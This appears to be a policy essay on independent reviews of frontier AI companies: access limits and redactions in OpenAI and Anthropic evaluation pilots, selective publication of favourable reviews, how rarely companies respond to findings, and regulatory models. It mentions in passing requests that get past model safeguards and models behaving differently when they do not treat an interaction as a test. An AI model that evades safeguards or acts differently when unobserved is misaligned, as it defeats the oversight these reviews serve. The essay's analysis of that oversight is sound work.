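Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. The pilot lasts six weeks, starting in early December. OpenAI pays for computing and provides equipment and a workspace, but Transluce accepts no fee. OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff for security or confidentiality problems and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

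The most serious restriction is that Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses internally but has not released, though it will have access to at least one. OpenAI says that this first phase of assessments concentrates on models during training and internal use, so the ban covers much of what the phase is meant to examine. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests worked well on released models but failed on an internal one, the public would learn only about the released models.

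The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would still learn about the failure, because it will receive the complete findings. Transluce can also take complaints directly to the committee. This is a safeguard because the committee is independent of OpenAI's management, but outsiders would have to rely on the committee to act.

Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This rule has a fair justification, since an employee may be mistaken or speaking loosely, but it gives OpenAI control over a kind of evidence that outsiders have few other ways to obtain. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such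 permissions "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as essential to the pilot.

OpenAI also keeps a list of employees with whom Apollo can talk freely. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. A clear list may protect the employees on it, because they know they have permission to talk. But it gives anyone who has noticed a problem and isn't on the list a strong reason to keep quiet, especially so soon after OpenAI dismissed a researcher who had been in contact with METR.

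Von Arx complained to NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that reviewers can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but says it falls short of Altman's promise. Transluce likewise describes its own pilot as "not comparable" to employee-level access. The two organisations plan a fuller assessment in early 2027.

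### Why companies set limits

The companies fear that private information will leak, and they have some reason to. METR (2026) disclosed two attacks on its systems. In March, someone stole a key that gave access to public AI models and used up a substantial amount of METR's credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes that neither attack reached sensitive information, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security.

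Attacks like these are a stronger reason to control where a reviewer reads something than to withhold it. If METR's staff work in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's computers, a break-in at METR exposes much less. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material on site to only part of the audit team, under a strict non-disclosure agreement, or having an AI system summarise it.

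Trade secrets are harder to handle because people can remember what they have seen. Reuters reports that the companies worried about evaluators taking secrets to their rivals. Ideas under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. An observer would make it harder for staff to speak candidly. The limit on working at two companies makes sense for individuals, but it would be damaging if it applied to whole organisations, because so few can do this work. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

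Secrets also overlap with the evidence about risk, another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters. For its November assessment, for example, METR could judge how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research only by seeing how Anthropic did that research, which competitors would also like to know. METR could freely publish its main conclusions but not most of its best evidence, and some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the secret.

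Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is partly a safety argument, since helping rivals move faster could increase the danger. Removing the information also suits a company about to sell shares to the public. Readers can't tell how much each motive mattered, because only Anthropic and METR know what was removed.

Cotra points out that secrecy also harms safety. Companies face social and legal barriers to sharing details with competitors privately, so they learn about each other's safety methods mainly from what they publish. If a company redacts how its monitoring works, its rivals can't copy the good parts. Cotra accepts that some redactions are unavoidable. Her test is whether other scientists can form their own view from the published evidence if they trust the reviewer to be honest, without having to trust the reviewer's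 judgement. The November assessment fails this test on its central question, though METR is not to blame.

Protecting customers' data is the least disputed reason to limit what reviewers may see and publish, and even the Forum's letter makes an exception for it. But the exception can deprive reviewers of records of real use, which may show how a model behaves when it isn't treating the interaction as a test.

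OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before reviewers publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay is sensible when a finding would help an attacker. It does less good when the finding is that an argument is weak, since nobody can exploit a weak argument the way they can exploit a security hole.

Gyges's more basic objection is that METR has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic can't take away. This is true of all these agreements. A company that withdrew access would attract bad publicity, which the companies probably care about more in a year when they have all made public promises. But that is a weak guarantee, and it works only if the reviewer is free to announce what happened.

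More access has so far come with more redaction. Anthropic removed nothing in May, when METR saw relatively little, but removed most of the best evidence in November, when METR saw far more. The later verdict is probably better informed, but outsiders are less able to check it.

### Showing only the favourable review

A company can also mislead readers without changing a word of any review, by choosing which reviews to publish. Suppose that a claim has a 30% chance of being flawed. Each reviewer catches a flaw 60% of the time and never faults a sound claim. If the company consults one reviewer, who finds nothing wrong, the chance that the claim is flawed falls to

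(0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7) ≈ 0.15

Now suppose that the company quietly consults three independent reviewers and publishes one favourable review. If the claim is flawed, the company will have a favourable review to show unless all three reviewers catch the flaw. The probability that at least one misses it is 1 − 0.6³ = 0.784, so the chance of a flaw is

(0.3 × 0.784) / (0.3 × 0.784 + 0.7) ≈ 0.25

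The published review is the same in both cases, and its author may have done excellent work. A reader who assumes there was only one reviewer will estimate the risk at 15% when it is 25%.

| What the company does | Chance that the claim is flawed |
|---|---|
| Consults nobody | 30% |
| Consults one reviewer and publishes a favourable review | 15% |
| Consults three and publishes only one favourable review | 25% |
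| Consults ten and publishes only one favourable review | 30% |
| Consults three and publishes all three reviews, all favourable | 3% |

With ten reviewers to choose from, the company can almost always find one who missed the flaw, so the favourable review is worth practically nothing. If it publishes everything, extra reviewers make the evidence much stronger. (The 3% figure depends on the reviewers missing flaws independently, which is optimistic.)

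If a company consults only one reviewer and would veto a bad review, a favourable review still lowers the chance of a flaw to 15%, because the company would have published it anyway. The veto affects what readers can infer when no review appears. In this example, a sound claim always gets a favourable review, so a missing review means that the reviewer found a flaw. Real reviews can also be late for innocent reasons, but a long silence should still worry people who know that a review had started.

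For that reason, METR's freedom to discuss its review while it was under way was a valuable protection in May. The four-company pilot removed that protection by letting companies leave without public disclosure. If a fifth company had joined and then left after seeing METR's private findings, the published report would be the same.

Even an unused veto can also affect a review, if the reviewer softens the draft to get it published. METR's May review was harsh, which suggests that METR didn't soften it much.

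AI companies could register each review before it starts, as medical researchers do with trials. Each entry would give the reviewer's name, the claims being reviewed and a publication date. Companies would have to list every reviewer they engaged for a claim, or some reviews could be left out of the register. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and registration would make this easier to spot.

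### Terms to look for in a published review

Before trusting a favourable review, a reader should find out whether the company could have blocked publication and how many other reviewers it consulted. If the review doesn't include this information, the 25% in the example is a safer figure to use than the 15%.

A list of what the reviewer asked for and didn't get is also useful to readers, and Transluce has promised one. If a company refused to show its network logs, for instance, readers would have only its word that a test was run offline. Readers need to know which models the review covers, because a verdict on released models is no evidence about a more capable model used internally.

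Redactions are tolerable if the reviewer can say which conclusions depend on the missing evidence. METR's November assessment includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which is a useful model for other reviewers. Because readers can't check whether the company removed trade secrets or embarrassing material, it also matters whether someone who can, such as a board committee or a regulator, has read the unredacted text.

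Finally, reviewers should disclose whether they could choose which staff to interview, whether anyone from management was present, and whether the company had to confirm what they heard. Wide access doesn't make up for poor work, and Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests also matter. But if a review discloses none of these terms, readers should give it little more weight than a review of the company's public documents.

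## What companies and regulators do with the findings

A company can ignore even an excellent review. A finding lowers risk only if somebody acts on it and the action works, and people are more likely to act when they have to answer for doing nothing.

Suppose reviewers find 60% of the serious flaws, the company tries to fix half of those, and 80% of its fixes work. The review then removes

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 24%

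of the flaws. Adding a second independent team, just as good as the first, would raise the detection rate to 84% and the share of flaws removed to 34%. Getting the company to try to fix everything the first team found would raise it to 48%. These figures are invented, but a company that already has competent reviewers may gain more from better follow-up than from more reviewers.

How a company can act on a review depends on the finding. If a reviewer shows that a model helps with a dangerous task, the company can retrain the model, add a safeguard or restrict access. If the reviewer shows that the argument in a risk report is weak, the company can gather better evidence or just reword the report. Anthropic's documented revisions after METR's comments made its reports more accurate but did not change the models.

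### The Belfer Center study

The best evidence on whether AI evaluations are acted on comes from the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Casper, Singh and colleagues published in November 2026. They collected 449 evaluations of advanced AI models that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, and looked for public signs that companies or policymakers had acted on the results.

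| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| All distinct findings in the 449 reports | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might be a credible safety hazard | 211 |
| Findings that met criteria for significant risk, set in advance | 179 |
| Significant findings without a specific, proportionate and publicly documented company response | 154 |

Companies had therefore responded publicly to only 25 of the 179 significant findings, or 14%.

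Casper and colleagues used the developers' own safety frameworks to decide what might be a hazard. This makes it hard for a company to dismiss the findings as irrelevant, since they concern dangers that developers say they care about. But the study may therefore leave out dangers that no framework mentions.

A company counted as having responded only if it publicly described a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. A promise to look into the problem would presumably not count, nor would a new filter that blocked the behaviour an evaluator had reported, if the company announced it without mentioning the evaluator.

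### Fixes that nobody announced

The 86% figure is a good estimate of how often outsiders can't confirm a fix, but not of how often companies do nothing.

Companies have reasons to fix a problem quietly. Describing a new safeguard in detail may help people get around it, and crediting an evaluator draws attention to the original failure. A company may also replace the model before it has fixed the problem. Sometimes companies act without telling the public, as when OpenAI set danger thresholds internally but did not publish them.

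A company may also be right to do nothing, because some findings are false alarms. Companies had little time to respond to the newest reports, which came out less than four months before the study.

A simple calculation gives a sense of how much these hidden fixes could matter. If companies fix a share f of the significant findings, and publicly credit the evaluator for a share a of those fixes, the study would observe

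f × a = 0.14

If companies publicly credit evaluators for half of their fixes, they fix 28% of the problems, and if they credit evaluators for a quarter, they fix 56%. They fix every problem only if they credit evaluators for one fix in seven. That is possible, but a company could easily supply better evidence if it wanted people to believe this.

The 14% could also overstate the companies' response. A company that credits an evaluator for a change may have planned it anyway, and a public description of a safeguard doesn't prove that it works. The study covers only published evaluations, so it misses problems that companies fixed after a private warning and damaging results that companies kept from being published.

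Casper and colleagues conclude that there is little public evidence that developers consistently respond to findings in ways that others can attribute and verify.

The study found that policymakers had also taken up few of the adverse findings, 40 of 211 (19%), and only one case involved binding action. The actual influence is probably greater, because a legislator may be persuaded by evaluations without citing them. But indirect influence on a future law doesn't address problems in the model that the evaluator tested, which people may already be using.

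### What journals get authors to change

Scientific journals have a simple way to make authors answer reviewers. If the authors don't reply, the editor can refuse to publish.

Hopewell and colleagues could measure the effects of peer review on 93 trial reports because the journals had published the submitted manuscripts and the reviews as well as the final papers. The few changes reviewers asked for were mostly improvements. In 27 cases authors toned down their conclusions to match their results, and in another 27 they added or clarified details of randomisation or blinding. But in 15 cases reviewers had authors add unplanned analyses, which makes it easier to mistake a chance result for a real one.

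Authors had to respond to the journals' reviewers. The main weakness, unlike the one in the Belfer Center study, was that reviewers asked for too little and sometimes for the wrong thing. Evaluators of AI models have reported many hazards, but an American AI company generally doesn't need approval from an evaluator or an editor to release a model.

The journal study is also a good reason to publish drafts. If an AI company published its original risk report, the reviewers' objections and the final version, anyone could count the changes.

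### How the FDA follows up an inspection

Editors can hold back a paper, but they rarely check whether the authors really did what they describe. Drug regulators go further. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finds problems at a factory that makes medicines, it usually proceeds like this:

1. At the end of the visit, the inspectors give the managers a written list of conditions that may break the law, known as a Form 483.
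2. The company has 15 business days to answer if it wants the FDA to consider its reply before deciding whether to send a warning letter. No law forces it to answer, but silence is risky. A good reply explains the cause of each problem, the correction and the date by which the company will finish it.
3. The FDA reviews the inspectors' report and the company's evidence, and decides whether official action is necessary.
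4. For serious violations, it may send a warning letter, which it publishes. The company normally has 15 working days to respond. Until it corrects the violations, the FDA may refuse to approve new drugs that the factory would make.
5. The FDA checks the corrections, usually by inspecting the factory again. It doesn't close the case on the strength of a promise.
6. If the company still fails to comply, the FDA can block imports from a foreign factory or ask a court to have products seized or production stopped.

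Even a regulator with strong legal powers may depend on an insider and need years to resolve a case. In 2005 Dinesh Thakur, a former employee of the Indian drug maker Ranbaxy, told the FDA that the company had falsified data. The FDA sent a warning letter about one of Ranbaxy's factories in 2006 and blocked imports of more than 30 of its medicines in 2008. Ranbaxy accepted a court-enforced agreement to reform in 2012 and pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2013.

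FDA inspectors compare a factory with detailed manufacturing rules, an advantage that AI reviewers lack. But deadlines, written replies and repeat inspections don't require such rules, so AI companies could adopt them now.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes a process for AI companies that looks a lot like the FDA's. An audit can end in a conditional pass, which makes the manager in charge of the work responsible for fixing the problems by a deadline. When the manager thinks the fixes are finished, the auditors return to check them, and any restrictions stay in place until that check is done. Staff who think the auditors are wrong can appeal.

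If a reviewer finds 50 requests that get past an AI model's safeguard, the company could train the model to refuse those 50 without fixing the underlying weakness. The reviewer should therefore retest with new requests of the same kind and keep some of them secret from the company.

### What laws and commitments require

Whether anyone has to follow steps like these depends mostly on what AI companies have agreed to. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) points out that the companies largely control how outsiders evaluate them. The laws and commitments described below change this only a little.

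| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Must outsiders review? | Who chooses them? | What follows an adverse finding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No | The company, if it wants a review | No set response; fines for breaking the law or the company's own framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed; takes effect in January 2027 | No | The company, if it wants a review | No set response; fines for violations |
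| EU code of practice | In use, but voluntary | Yes, with exceptions | The company | The company must bring the risk down to an acceptable level; the European Commission can intervene |
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026; voluntary | Yes, as a promise | The company | A committee of the company's board considers it |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill introduced in July 2026 | Yes, for some developers | Depends on the final text | Depends on the final text |
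| US standards body | Companies were discussing it in September 2026 | Tests before release | Undecided | Undecided |

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators, but they can report that they used none. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation, including for materially false statements about catastrophic risk. An outside finding could therefore have legal consequences if it showed that a company had misled the public or failed to follow its framework, but not if it showed only that the framework was too weak.

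In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend this design as a way to gather evidence for later policy. They say the state trusts companies to design their own precautions, while government bodies gain some power to verify what the companies claim. They also think California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models. California's law has inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act has shorter deadlines for reporting incidents and fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations, but it doesn't require outside review either.

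The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the most demanding of the arrangements already in use. Companies that sign it agree to have qualified, independent evaluators test their most advanced models for large-scale risks. A company can skip these tests if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it has searched properly and found no qualified evaluator. The second exception could matter a good deal because there are so few evaluators.

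Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. But the AI Act, the law behind the code, binds companies whether they sign or not. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to order them to restrict or recall a model. It can also appoint its own experts to evaluate a model. This comes closest to the FDA's position, because the Commission doesn't have to rely on a reviewer the company picked.

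**The White House accord.** On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division signed a voluntary accord. Each company promised to set up internal controls, have an independent external auditor assess whether those controls work, and form a board committee to consider the auditor's reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding". The government task force that oversees it has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*).

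Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies agreed in December to each hire an auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for its technical controls in place and aims to have held a board committee meeting on compliance. A committee could therefore meet before the auditor has any finished standards to audit against, and the companies have set no date for the auditors to finish.

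Under the accord, auditors also check whether a company's controls work, but the company writes the standards for those controls. As in any compliance review, a company with weak standards could pass. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives some reason to worry about this, as it found that leading companies' safety frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority over decisions. Without clear authority, an auditor may not know who has to respond to a finding.

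**Proposals for the United States.** The FRONTIER Act would turn some of these promises into law. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes requirements, including independent audits and incident reports, that increase with the developer's size. The bill would set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, so it could displace laws like California's. OpenAI supports it, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

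Congress may not pass the bill even if a company it would regulate supports it. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

The standards body is at an earlier stage. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed it in July and modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that supervises American brokers. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that by September, leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release. The comparison with FINRA is encouraging only if the AI body gets similar powers. FINRA can fine brokers and ban them from the industry, and the government's securities regulator supervises it.

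### When the company thinks the reviewer is wrong

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change how companies behave without other tools, including a duty to fix deficiencies. Rubio-Licht goes further and argues that a company whose model fails should have to make it safe or not release it.

Reviewers make mistakes. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), which Bogen helped to write, warns that it is still very hard to build tests that measure what assessors want to measure. If any adverse finding could block a release, one faulty test could hold up a harmless model for months. Companies would also have a stronger reason to choose lenient reviewers and show them less, at least while companies make both decisions.

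The US Department of Transportation follows a milder rule. When the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, makes a recommendation to the department, the department has 90 days to give a formal written answer. It can refuse, but must explain why in detail. A similar rule would suit disputes over AI findings, such as whether a staff survey is enough evidence that a risk is very low. The company could keep its conclusion but would have to defend it in public, and other experts could judge the reply.

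A finding that anyone can reproduce, such as a safeguard that fails whenever somebody rewords a request, needs a stronger response. The company should have to fix the problem or restrict the model until it passes a retest. If the company objects that the test is wrong, a second evaluator whom neither side chose alone can repeat it.

The six companies that signed the White House accord could put these terms into the contracts they are due to sign with auditors by 31 December. Each contract could name the executive who must answer the auditor's findings, set a deadline for the answer, give the auditor the right to retest, and require the company to publish its reply beside the finding. This doesn't need a new law, but without one a company could drop the terms when the contract ends.
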